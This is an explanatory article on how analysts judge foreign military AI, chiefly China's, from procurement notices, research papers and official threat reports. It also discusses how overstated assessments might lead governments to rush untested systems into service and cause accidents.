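# Open-source assessment of foreign military AI and the risk of accidents

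## Open-source threat assessment, military AI and the argument about accidents

Open-source assessment of foreign military artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to judge how far another country's armed forces have got with AI, using material that anyone can lawfully obtain. In March 2025, for example, a military unit in China's Anhui Province published a notice asking for a cyber range, a practice ground for attacking and defending computer networks, that would work with the commercial Chinese AI model DeepSeek. Analysts abroad then had to decide whether the unit would soon be using one or only hoped to.

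The unit wanted functions it called "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, said this made clear that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, was exploring the use of leading commercial models in cyber operations. They cautioned that public notices do not support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. They still argued, based partly on such notices, for tighter limits on China's access to American chips.

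Governments have to act on evidence like this while it is incomplete. Some of their responses are harmless even if the evidence turns out to be thin. But a government that believes a rival is pulling ahead may also rush its own systems into service before testing is finished, and those systems may fail and kill people unintentionally. Whether this happens, and how much bad assessment contributes to it, is disputed.

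### Open-source intelligence and threat assessment

Open-source intelligence is intelligence drawn from material that anyone may lawfully obtain, rather than from secret sources such as agents or intercepted messages. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives a slightly more exact official definition in *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*. The information must be publicly or commercially available, which includes satellite pictures sold by private firms as well as newspapers, and it must answer a specific question that the agencies have.

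The public material on military AI consists largely of procurement notices, research papers, official speeches and parades. Armed forces publish request notices to invite bids and award notices to name the winner. The Anhui notice was a request. Parades show equipment that is finished, or looks finished. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft built to fly beside piloted jets drew the attention at China's parade of September 2025.

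A threat assessment is a reasoned judgement of what a rival can do, what it intends, and how sure the analyst is. Defence analysts often compress the first two parts into a formula, threat = capability × intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it a little differently:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

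Nobody puts real numbers into this formula. Singer multiplied the factors to show that the product falls to zero if either factor does, so neither a heavily armed ally nor an unarmed enemy is a threat. He was writing about Cold War disarmament, where it mattered that a state could lower the other side's fear by reducing either factor. The popular version drops his words "perception" and "estimated", which make clear that a government responds to its own estimate of the rival. That estimate can be wrong even if the rival hasn't changed.

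Confidence, the remaining part, is easy to confuse with probability. ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive that sets standards for American intelligence analysis, distinguishes the two. Likelihood is how probable it is that something is so or will happen, while confidence reflects the grounds for the judgement, including how much source material the analyst has, how good it is, and how well she understands the subject. In another notice that McFaul and Bresnick describe, from August 2025, a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based tool to translate documents, answer questions and analyse flight paths. An analyst might write that PLA units are probably using commercial models for translation by now, but that her confidence is low because she has seen requests and no deliveries. A minister needs to hear both parts, because "probably" alone does not convey how limited the evidence is.

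Analysts who follow the ODNI standard must also consider denial and deception, the chance that the other side has hidden or faked the evidence. An armed force that knows foreigners read its notices can withhold sensitive ones or publish misleading ones.

In this field, "intention" can mean either a government's political intention to use force, including against whom and when, or an armed force's intention to acquire something. Analysts generally find political intention harder to judge than capability, because they can see tanks but not plans. A request notice is close to direct evidence of an intention to acquire, because the buyer has written down what it wants. The argument about accidents mostly concerns this second kind of intention, which the rest of the discussion calls a rival's aims.

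### What counts as military AI, and why it is hard to count

Military AI is AI used by armed forces for any purpose. Much of it is routine, such as logistics software. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, first lists algorithms that help with recruiting and promotion, then surveillance, early warning of attack, and battlefield uses.

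Decision support systems, which sort data and propose options or targets to a human commander, are used closer to the fighting. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, name the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta as examples, and found the PLA asking for systems of the same general type. Military AI also includes vehicles and weapons that can act partly on their own, from a single drone that navigates without a pilot to a swarm that coordinates itself. Other kinds include software for breaking into or defending computer networks, and tools for propaganda and deception, such as deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people).

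Analysts routinely count ships and missiles. *The Military Balance*, the yearbook of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, does this for every country's forces. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing Threats to U.S. Vital Interests* calls the yearbook excellent but complains that it is mainly a tally of hardware, often with nothing on how capable the equipment is or how well its owners maintain it. Even a limited tally gives analysts a starting point, but they often have none for AI. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, writes that AI systems, unlike ships or ballistic missiles, "cannot be easily counted". There are several reasons for this, and they compound one another.

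Military AI is hard to assess from open sources partly because it is software. A trained model is a file, which is easy to copy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) encountered this problem in a civilian setting when it and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated American companies' use of Chinese models. Someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, and the committees concluded that tracing the results is far harder than locating a piece of equipment. An armed force can do the same out of public view. An analyst would learn little even from counting the copies, since the same file may sit unused in a laboratory or run in every headquarters. A drone on a runway also looks the same in satellite images before and after an update that changes what it can do.

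CNAS expected that the shift from hardware to software would make it harder for governments to judge one another's military strength, and so raise the risk of miscalculation. It also acknowledged that AI that collects and analyses intelligence might make military power easier to assess.

AI is also general-purpose. Scharre likens it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and an analyst would have no clear way to measure how much military electricity a rival has. Spending on AI is hard to identify in budgets because it is included in spending on aircraft, radios and payroll systems. AI is also hard to define. When Probasco and colleagues collected Chinese requests that were "AI-related", the label covered virtual reality platforms, data management and smart manufacturing as well as language models and autonomous vehicles. They did not count the requests by technique or military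 task because some were too vague to sort and others involved several at once, so a total that looked precise might have been misleading.

Much of the technology is also commercial. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, private laboratories, not the Chinese government, build the country's most capable models. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* similarly found that newer firms outside the traditional defence industry won more of the contracts in its data than any other category of supplier. An analyst can download a public model and test it, which nobody can do with a foreign submarine. But she learns only what is available to the PLA and everyone else, not what any unit has managed to do with it.

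Finally, outsiders cannot see how well a military AI system works. A photograph of a warship shows its size, its radar and roughly what it can fire, but a photograph of a drone does not show whether it chooses its own route or a soldier steers it by radio, or how often its software mistakes a tractor for a tank. Even the owner may not know how reliable the system is, because AI systems can seem "deceptively capable", in CNAS's phrase, doing well in the laboratory, sometimes better than people, and then failing badly once conditions change. If the owner discovers these weaknesses only by testing, an outsider reading the owner's notices is poorly placed to discover them.

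### Testing, evaluation and accidents

Testing and evaluation means the trials that show whether a system works, and fails safely, in the conditions where it will be used. American documents often call this "test, evaluation, verification and validation". Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether a system that meets it does the job the user needs done.

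Machine learning makes all of this harder. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by engineers, and it may behave unpredictably when it meets something the examples did not cover. Some military tasks, such as early warning of nuclear attack, which CNAS mentions, have hardly any examples to learn from. In 2017 JASON, a scientific advisory group, told the US Department of Defense that the deep neural networks of the time were immature in respects including reliability and maintainability, and that it was unclear whether the usual methods of checking software would work on them. That assessment is nine years old and concerned much weaker systems, but it explains why trials matter so much.

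The accident rate of a mature aircraft is known, but Scharre points out that a new technology has no known rate yet, and that engineers also run trials partly to find it. A commander who skips the trials therefore does not know how large a risk he is accepting.

A system is fielded when ordinary units have received it and use it, not when they want it, have ordered it or are trying it out. Rushed deployment means fielding a system before completing the testing that its own programme or rules required. Speed alone does not make a deployment rushed. Many of the PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues read gave the contractor only three to six months, but a prototype built to a short deadline can still go through years of trials afterwards. A programme can also take decades and still skip tests at the end. According to Scharre, safety depends on whether an armed force takes shortcuts, not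 on how early it starts.

An accident is unintended harm from a system's failure, its misuse by its operators, or its interaction with other systems. Failure is the most familiar cause, such as when software identifies an ambulance as a missile launcher. Misuse includes approving a list of proposed targets without reading it. Scharre illustrates interaction with the "flash crash" in finance, in which automated trading programs react to one another within milliseconds and prices swing sharply before anyone can intervene. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when this happens, but rival states have no regulator above them that could impose a similar halt on their armies.

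The definition deliberately covers more than malfunctions. An autonomous patrol vehicle on a disputed border might fire, exactly as programmed, when a human sentry would have held back because he knew his government did not want a war. CNAS treats such actions as a danger in their own right, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Under this definition, any resulting harm is an accident, but a strike that commanders intended is not, even if it is unlawful.

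### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument can be set out in full:

1. Public sources show a rival's aims better than its fielded systems.
2. Assessments built on those sources can therefore overstate the rival.
3. A perceived rival advance makes a government speed up its own military AI.
4. Speeding up cuts testing.
5. Less testing causes more accidents.

If all five hold, some military accidents come from governments hurrying to match a rival that was never as far ahead as they thought.

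Premises 1 and 2 concern knowledge, and the other three concern conduct. The two groups depend on each other less than the numbering suggests. A government with an accurate picture of a rival's progress may take fright just as easily as one with an inflated picture, and accidents would then follow in the way the last three premises describe, even without a bad assessment. Open-source assessments could also overstate rivals all the time without most governments reacting. Premise 2 says only that assessments *can* overstate, so it allows that they may also understate, because an armed force may field things that it never advertised for.

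Premise 3 also does not require anyone to have made a real advance. CNAS describes a self-fulfilling prophecy in which countries rush to deploy insufficiently tested systems because they fear that others will deploy first. Each government's haste then gives the others evidence that this fear was justified.

Scharre and CNAS, where he is director of studies, accept the second half of the argument, that fear of falling behind could lead armed forces to cut corners on testing and so field unsafe systems.

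Others think delay is the greater danger. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief of acquisition, wrote in 2020 that "The only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it." Probasco and colleagues likewise argue that China's short procurement deadlines give the Pentagon a reason to reform its own procurement, though they want adoption to be responsible as well as quick. People who hold this view need not reject any of the five premises. They can accept that haste causes some accidents and reply that losing a war to a better-equipped enemy would be worse.

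A third group denies that there is a race. Heather Roff argued in 2019 that the phrase "AI arms race" misrepresents the competition among countries. Scharre agrees, at least if an arms race means abnormally fast military growth driven by rivalry. But he thinks that merely believing in a race is enough to make a government careless, so he advises officials to stop using the phrase.

The remaining group looks for the causes of accidents inside organisations. Sociologists who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 blamed institutional pressures that distorted NASA's perception of risk. An armed force could deceive itself about an AI system in the same way, even if it had completed all its scheduled tests and faced no foreign rival.

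## How governments produce and publish their assessments

An official judgement about a rival's military AI begins when someone chooses the question. Others collect and translate the material, analysts from several agencies argue over the wording, and officials decide how much of the result to publish. The Anhui unit's request for a DeepSeek-compatible cyber range can illustrate these steps, though what American agencies concluded from it, if anything, is not public.

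### From a question to a public report

Some assessments answer a question from a minister who has a decision to make, such as whether to tighten limits on chip exports, while the law requires others. Congress requires the yearly report on worldwide threats, which the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) last published in March. It also requires the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the latest in a twenty-five-year-old series.

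The evidence an analyst needs depends on how officials word the question. The Anhui notice alone is enough to answer "Does the PLA want commercial language models for cyber operations?", but answering "Do PLA units use them?" requires evidence of delivery and use.

Collectors then look for that evidence. Those working with open sources must save copies of notices, research papers and speeches quickly, because Chinese websites sometimes remove pages or block foreign visitors. For the Anhui unit, they might look for an award notice or a military newspaper article about soldiers training on the new range.

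Translation, the next step, can change the meaning. The Chinese word *zhineng*, usually translated as "intelligent" or "smart", appears in the names of both machine-learning systems and fairly ordinary automated equipment. "Intelligent attack" in the Anhui notice might mean software that plans an intrusion by itself, or a menu of scripted ones. Pentagon officials write that PLA leaders want "assassin's mace" capabilities, and add "silver bullet" in brackets. The Chinese expression, *shashoujian*, is also an everyday term for a trump card in sport, business or war, and sounds much less sinister than "assassin's mace" does in English.

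An all-source analyst then compares the public material with secret sources. An intercepted message might show that the unit received its cyber range, or that the contractor never delivered it. Sometimes the secret sources contain nothing on the subject, and the analyst has to judge whether that is because nothing happened or because no one was collecting intelligence on it.

One analyst or a small team writes the draft, and colleagues elsewhere seek changes. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts within ODNI, manages this process for the annual assessment, and in 2026 it worked with every intelligence agency and the wider government. Agencies that disagree may settle on vaguer wording that all of them can accept. A dissenting agency can record its objection in a formal secret estimate, but a public version may omit it. For example, the paper on Iraq's weapons that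 American agencies published in October 2002 dropped caveats that were in the secret estimate.

The analysts also decide how confident they are. Officials then prepare the public version by removing whatever would reveal a source, which also removes much of the evidence. In the foreword to the 2026 assessment, the agencies offer policymakers "additional information in a classified setting".

### What "probably" and "almost certainly" mean

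The ODNI directive ICD 203 requires American analysts to use probability words that each stand for a set range of percentages. British analysts have a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, with slightly different words and ranges.

| American term | Range | Nearest British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
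| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probably | 55–80% | Likely, probably | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certainly | 95–99% | Almost certainly | 95–100% |

"Probably" is weaker than it sounds, since an analyst who uses it may think there is a 45% chance that she is wrong. A conclusion that depends on two probable judgements may not itself be probable. For example, an analyst might put the chance that the Anhui unit received its cyber range at 70%, and the chance that the unit uses the range with DeepSeek, if it has one, also at 70%. She could write "probably" for each. But the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, or about even, so she could not write that the unit is probably using DeepSeek on its new range.

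The agencies use these words throughout the 2026 assessment without printing the ranges, so a reader who doesn't know ICD 203 has to guess them. The wording can also change when officials present the assessment. In the written version, the agencies state that rivals will study American plans for missile defence "almost certainly for the purposes of shaping their own missile development programs". Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate on the day of its release. Her prepared remarks, printed in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), use "probably" instead. On the ICD 203 scale, that lowers the likelihood from at least 95% to perhaps as little as 55%. Neither text explains the difference, which may only be a speechwriter's paraphrase.

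### Who does the open-source work

The CIA runs the best-known American open-source unit, the Open Source Enterprise. It descends from a service the government set up in 1941 to monitor foreign radio broadcasts. The public could subscribe to many of its translations until the end of 2013, when the government stopped selling them. Outside researchers have since relied more on their own translations. The Defense Intelligence Agency has a separate open-source centre for the armed forces. Most of what the two units produce goes only to officials.

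The armed forces also pay for work that anyone can read. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, which the US Air Force created within its Air University, translates PLA textbooks and other military writing in a series called *In Their Own Words*. The series includes the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University. The Naval War College has a maritime counterpart, the China Maritime Studies Institute. Translated textbooks show how Chinese officers teach and argue about future war, but they are poor evidence of what equipment a unit has.

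Officials also use the work of research institutes. RAND, a non-profit, does much of its work on China for the Defense Department and the individual services. CSET, which collects and translates Chinese procurement notices, started in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was worried about risks from advanced AI. Funders influence which questions researchers ask, though this doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong.

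### The Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026

The agencies used information available up to 14 March 2026 and wrote mainly about threats in the year ahead. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), AI is far more prominent in this edition than in the previous two. In 2024 the agencies focused on fake content, surveillance and the possibility that AI would help design chemical weapons. In 2025 they highlighted Russia's use of AI against drones in battle and China's plan to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

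Even so, the 2026 edition contains little about foreign military AI. The U.S. Intelligence Community writes that AI has already influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts, which it calls a significant shift in warfare, but it does not name the conflicts or the armed forces. It adds that AI could help design weapons, influence cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous, which applies to any country with the skill to use the technology. The agencies also warn that people need to reduce the risks of autonomy before these applications are "broadly deployed", so they share at least part of the worry about fielding systems too early.

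The agencies are more specific about China. They call it "the most capable competitor" in AI, and write that it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030 and is using its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships to spread AI at home and abroad. These claims cover all of China's AI, most of which is commercial. The agencies don't name any AI system that the PLA has fielded. They judge that the PLA is "probably" making "steady but uneven progress" on the capabilities it would need to seize Taiwan, but don't mention AI as one of those capabilities.

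The agencies show no evidence for what they write about AI. The passage cites no source and has no figures apart from dates. The agencies use none of the probability words found throughout the rest of the document and give no confidence level. For missiles, by contrast, they count more than 3,000 that threaten American territory and project more than 16,000 by 2035. Readers can check that forecast later, unlike the claim of "robust progress in AI".

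Gabbard's prepared remarks to the Senate went a little further than the written assessment. They include the words "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", a scenario that does not appear in the assessment. The next day, she told the House intelligence committee that she was presenting the agencies' assessments and not her personal views (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). It is unclear whether the line about China overtaking the United States came from the agencies' assessments or her personal views.

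Journalists can make a claim still more definite when they report it. Gabbard's prepared text blamed "cyber actors", without naming a country, for an extortion campaign in August 2025 that used an AI tool against governments, hospitals and others. Defense One called the operation "China-run", though Gabbard may have added something to that effect when she spoke.

Critics have also complained that the assessment is too cautious. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) praised its treatment of the cyber landscape but said that it "hedges on the most pressing threats", including adversaries' current cyber operations and the most likely course of a Taiwan crisis. Analysts should hedge when their evidence is thin, but agencies also hedge when they can't agree or when a firm statement would reveal a source, and the published wording looks much the same in each case.

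### The Pentagon's China report of December 2025

The Pentagon released its latest report on 23 December 2025. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, points out that officials concentrated on new developments and did not repeat earlier background. A subject missing from this edition may therefore have been covered in an earlier one. Most of the report also covers events only up to the end of 2024. Both DeepSeek notices that McFaul and Bresnick describe date from 2025 and fall outside that period. By October 2026, most of the report's information about AI was nearly two years old.

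The executive summary and the body give different impressions of China's military AI. In the summary, Pentagon officials write that China "continues to accelerate" its development of military technology, including military AI. In the chapter on industry, they write that Chinese firms were advertising unmanned systems that supposedly used AI to navigate and coordinate with one another, but that a person generally still had to program fixed targets beforehand, steer the system remotely or give it extensive inputs. Exhibits at the Zhuhai Airshow in November 2024 included a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter meant to control drones flying beside it, and aircraft with modules for releasing swarms. Officials judged that the AI features advertised with these systems were either "aspirational" claims about the future or "modest" capabilities for narrow uses.

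This is the most informative judgement on Chinese military AI in either American report, and it lowers the estimate. As far as the text shows, officials reached it by looking at open sources, namely exhibits and sales claims, and asking what the equipment could do at the time.

Officials report less about fielded systems. They write that China's defence industry was "delivering" AI capabilities to the PLA, but they do not name any. The PLA was still working out its doctrine for AI-enabled war and experimenting throughout 2024. It was also studying the use of AI and unmanned systems in Ukraine and bringing lessons from that war into its exercises. All of this could be true whether the PLA had fielded AI widely or hardly at all. The clearest statement about use concerns hackers affiliated with the Chinese state, who had used AI to scout networks, to help trick people into giving them access,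 and to refine their commands. Officials do not say whether any of these hackers served in the PLA.

The same officials had more specific evidence about hardware. In December 2024 a large drone, the WZ-9 Divine Eagle, was seen operating intermittently from an airbase in the South China Sea, and the officials inferred that it was "semi-operational". An appendix lists fielded missiles by type and range. The passages on AI contain no comparable sighting or list.

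Officials are most specific about commercial AI. They write that Chinese firms and universities narrowed the gap with leading American language models in 2024, although a shortage of advanced chips held them back. They also write that DeepSeek and its parent company had stockpiled about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain some two million processor dies, the bare silicon from which chips are made, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. They infer the military benefits from this commercial progress. Language models would be useful for writing code in cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and producing propaganda, and China's policy of military-civil fusion, which channels civilian technology to the armed forces, gives the PLA "an opportunity" to build them into military systems. Officials do not say whether the PLA had done so.

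The headline of DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) mentions "military" and "progress" together, so a hurried reader can easily miss that the progress was made by companies and universities. The article also quotes the previous edition of the Pentagon report, in which officials drew directly on PLA publications. Chinese military researchers had complained that they lacked staff who knew foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing fake content, and American officials reasoned that generative AI might fill the gap. The complaint is good evidence of a need, but it doesn't show that the PLA had found a tool to meet it.

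The report's tone also changed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that recent editions had stressed the looming challenge of China's military build-up, while this one highlighted President Trump's efforts to stabilise relations. In the preface, officials describe those relations as stronger than they have been for years. Because the adjectives may follow American policy, the specific findings are a better guide to whether the PLA has advanced between editions.

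### Britain and China

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024. Its analysts judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the following two years. They included the Probability Yardstick, which defines terms such as "almost certainly", and explained that they combine classified intelligence with open, academic and industry sources. Readers could not tell which judgements, if any, depended on classified intelligence. The assessment covered only cyber threats, not military AI as a whole, and included threats from criminals as well as states.

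China's government publishes no regular equivalent. The closest document is its defence white paper of July 2019, *China's National Defense in the New Era*. It accuses the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" through new technology and new institutions, and states that the military use of AI is accelerating and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". It does not use a probability scale or give evidence about any particular American system.

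The detailed Chinese work on American forces is mostly unpublished, but much of its raw material is public. *Private Eyes* (2023), a report by the American threat intelligence company Recorded Future, describes how PLA organisations buy data and analysis on foreign forces from private Chinese firms, drawn from sources such as foreign governments, think tanks, universities and defence companies. Elsa Kania's CNAS report *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that the PLA's early thinking about AI in war owed much to careful study of American programmes. Some of the ideas an American analyst finds in a Chinese officer's article about AI may therefore be American in origin.

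The United States makes its military AI fairly easy to study. From the DefenseScoop article alone, a Chinese analyst could learn that the Pentagon had just launched a platform called GenAI.mil for millions of its staff, that Google's Gemini was the first product on it, and that xAI's Grok models would follow in early 2026, cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. American analysts seldom get a supplier, a date and a security level for a PLA system from a single article. But the Chinese analyst would still not know what soldiers do with GenAI.mil or how well it works. The article mentions only that the launch met with mixed reviews and many questions.

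### What outsiders cannot know

Nobody outside government can tell how much of a published American judgement rests on secret evidence. For example, the Pentagon's report gives a figure of two million Huawei dies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had published much the same figure in March 2025 and attributed it to government officials. A reader who sees both may think that two sources agree, when both figures may come from the same source. The Pentagon may also have had secret records that confirmed the figure.

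Omissions are just as hard to interpret. The U.S. Intelligence Community named no fielded Chinese military AI system in March 2026. There may have been few to name, the agencies may have failed to find them, or they may have found several and withheld the information to protect a source. In their pages on weapons of mass destruction, the agencies acknowledge that dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, make new developments harder to detect. They do not say this about AI, although the same problem arises there.

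Publishing a level of confidence would help, because the public would learn from a "low confidence" rating that the evidence is thin without learning what it is. But Beijing would also learn that American collectors had learned little, which is a reason for the agencies to withhold the rating.

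## What procurement notices and research papers show about military AI

American agencies publish little about the AI that the PLA has in service. Most public knowledge comes from researchers outside government who read thousands of Chinese procurement notices and smaller numbers of articles and patents by Chinese military scientists. What such a document can prove depends largely on how far along the project was when it was written.

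### The ladder of evidence

A military AI system passes through six stages. An armed force states an aim, publishes a request, awards a contract, takes delivery, fields the system and uses it in combat. Evidence of a later stage is also evidence of the earlier ones, because a unit that uses a system in combat must have wanted and obtained it. But a published request doesn't show that a system was delivered or used, because a project can fail at any point. For example, there may be no bidders, the contractor's software may not work, or the unit may abandon it after a month's trial.

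| Kind of source | Highest rung it normally reaches | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and speeches | Stated aim | Whether anyone has ordered anything |
| Research papers | Stated aim, sometimes with a laboratory result | Whether any unit wants the result |
| Patents | Stated aim, with a design on paper | Whether anyone has built the design |
| Request notices | Request | Whether a supplier could meet it |
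| Award notices | Award | Whether the supplier delivered something that works |
| Parades | Delivery | Whether the equipment is real, and what it can do |
| Satellite images | Fielding, for hardware only | What software the hardware runs |

Most procurement notices and research papers are better evidence of a rival's aims for military AI than of the systems it has fielded. This is the first premise of the argument about accidents.

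Research papers and patents are hard to place on the ladder. A scientist at a military university can spend years on a technique that no unit ever orders, and a contractor can build a system using methods it never publishes. A paper may report a laboratory result, which a general's speech does not, but it isn't evidence of military demand. A patent can show even less, because an inventor can apply for one without having built a working product.

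A military parade can be weaker evidence of AI weapons than it looks. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), treats the Beijing parade of September 2025 as a display of early results from "intelligentization", the PLA's term for bringing AI into warfare. But of the three signs of intelligentization that the *People's Daily* advertised before the parade, only the unmanned combat systems were weapons. The other two were simulations that helped to rehearse the parade and AI that registered and monitored equipment.

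No source can show that China's People's Liberation Army has used an AI system in a major war, because it has not fought one since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

### Finding AI among thousands of notices

For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), CSET searched more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. AI accounted for about 1.9% of the public contracts that the PLA awarded between April and November 2020. The 343 contracts make up only about 0.5% of the full set of records, evidently because that set included other kinds of records.

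The PLA seemed to be buying AI mostly for intelligence analysis, information warfare, predictive maintenance, and navigation and target recognition in autonomous vehicles. CSET estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military.

The 2020 records describe the market two years before ChatGPT and are a poor baseline for CSET's two later studies, which use notices from January 2023 to December 2024. One study covers 2,857 awards and the other more than 9,000 requests. The later awards average about 1,400 a year, roughly four times the earlier figure of 343, but the two counts used different methods. The researchers sorted the later notices partly with GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2025, so they cannot have sorted the 2020 records in the same way. A broader search would find more contracts even if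 the PLA had bought no more.

The spending figures are also hard to compare. In the later study, the 2,090 awards that state a price total $535.5 million over two years, while the figure of $1.6 billion a year is an estimate for the PLA as a whole. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that spending fell.

CSET's researchers first searched the awards for possible AI cases using a list of Chinese keywords, including "machine learning", "face recognition", "unmanned" and "algorithm". They then compared each title with two more lists, one of words that suggested AI and one of words that ruled it out, such as "hospital" and "canteen". Separately, they used GPT-4.1-mini to classify each notice against a written definition. They accepted the result when the keywords and the model matched, and a person read the notice and decided when they didn't. Probasco and colleagues used the same method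 for the requests.

The definition is broad, covering anything that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, hardware that may run them, and the collection, processing or labelling of data. The keywords are also broad, and include "software", "server" and "experiment". A notice for a searchable archive might match the keyword "information retrieval", and the model might classify it as data processing. Nobody would then read the notice, because the keyword search and the model would agree.

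The researchers checked some of the model's output by hand, including its translations and the names and prices it extracted. They describe the results as accurate but give no error rate.

An error rate would be useful because AI contracts are so rare. Suppose that exactly 343 of 66,000 records concern AI, and that a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Both rates are hypothetical, not measurements of CSET's filters.

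- AI records that the filter catches: 0.95 × 343 ≈ 326
- Other records that it wrongly flags: 0.01 × 65,657 ≈ 657
- All flagged records: 326 + 657 = 983
- Share of flagged records that are right: 326 ÷ 983 ≈ 33%

A filter that sounds excellent returns a list in which two-thirds of the records are not about AI. There are about 191 other records for every AI record, so mislabeling even a small share of them produces more false positives than there are AI records.

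A second filter can solve most of this problem if it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Both filters will then wrongly flag only about 7 of the 65,657 other records. Their results will differ on about 1,330 records, few enough for a person to read. If that person makes no mistakes, the final list will have about 349 entries, 98% of them correct. But if the same words cause errors in both filters, both will wrongly flag the same 657 records, and nobody will check them. CSET's procedure probably falls between these two cases. Matching keywords and asking a language model are different methods, but the researchers gave both the same broad idea of what counts as AI.

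Even human readers can't always tell whether a procurement request involves AI. In requests about satellites, Probasco and colleagues often could not tell whether "algorithm" meant an AI technique or ordinary orbital mechanics. The Chinese word for "target" was also ambiguous, since engineers use it for any object that a sensor detects. The researchers tended to keep doubtful cases, including those about cyber operations, so their account probably includes some projects that don't use AI.

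### What the PLA asked for

Some of the requests are surprisingly detailed. One buyer wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that could replace the faces and heads of people in videos, with a searchable library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others asked for software to recognise submarines in sonar data, a tool to translate Ukrainian documents, and a language model to detect early signs of epidemics. Several buyers were interested in advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

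Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes this much partly to attract commercial companies that have not worked for it before. However, many requests exclude newer companies by requiring bidders to have been in business for at least three years.

Performance figures in a procurement request are what the buyer wants, but they are easy to misread as claims about an existing product. One buyer, for example, asked for cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and for the ability to identify a person from the side of the face with up to 97% accuracy.

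Some of the 9,000 documents are "disclosures of procurement intent", which fall slightly short of a request because the unit is only announcing that it plans to buy something. A single project might produce a disclosure, then a tender, then a second tender if too few companies bid, so the 9,000 documents may represent fewer than 9,000 projects.

Most of the projects are small, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. They infer from the low budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, that many requests were for trials or prototypes and that the PLA may not have expected much from any one of them. This inference is plausible for a new decision support system but weaker for the cameras, access gates and licence-plate readers that many bases wanted, because a short deadline could also mean that the buyer wanted ready-made goods.

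The requests do not show whether any supplier developed a workable system that the PLA then adopted, and Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they have no information on how well such systems perform in tests or operations. The requests are no longer online, so other researchers would struggle to follow up individual projects.

If each of 9,000 requests counts as one system, the number that reaches ordinary units depends on what share of requests end in a delivery and what share of delivered systems the PLA fields. Nobody outside China knows either share, so the percentages below are assumptions, used to show how much this uncertainty matters.

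| | Low assumptions | High assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Share delivered | 20% | 60% |
| Systems delivered | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| Share of delivered systems fielded | 25% | 50% |
| Systems fielded | 450 | 2,700 |

The second result is six times the first, and both are consistent with the requests. An analyst who favours the low assumptions would write that 95% of the projects never reached ordinary units, while one who favours the high assumptions would write that the PLA had fielded thousands of AI systems in two years.

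Comparing the number of award notices with the number of requests does not reliably show how many requests lead to a contract. There are 2,857 awards and about 9,000 requests, a ratio of nearly one to three, but an award in one collection need not have a matching request in the other. Some awards are sole-source purchases, in which the buyer picks a supplier without a competition, and the PLA may also invite bids publicly but not publish the result.

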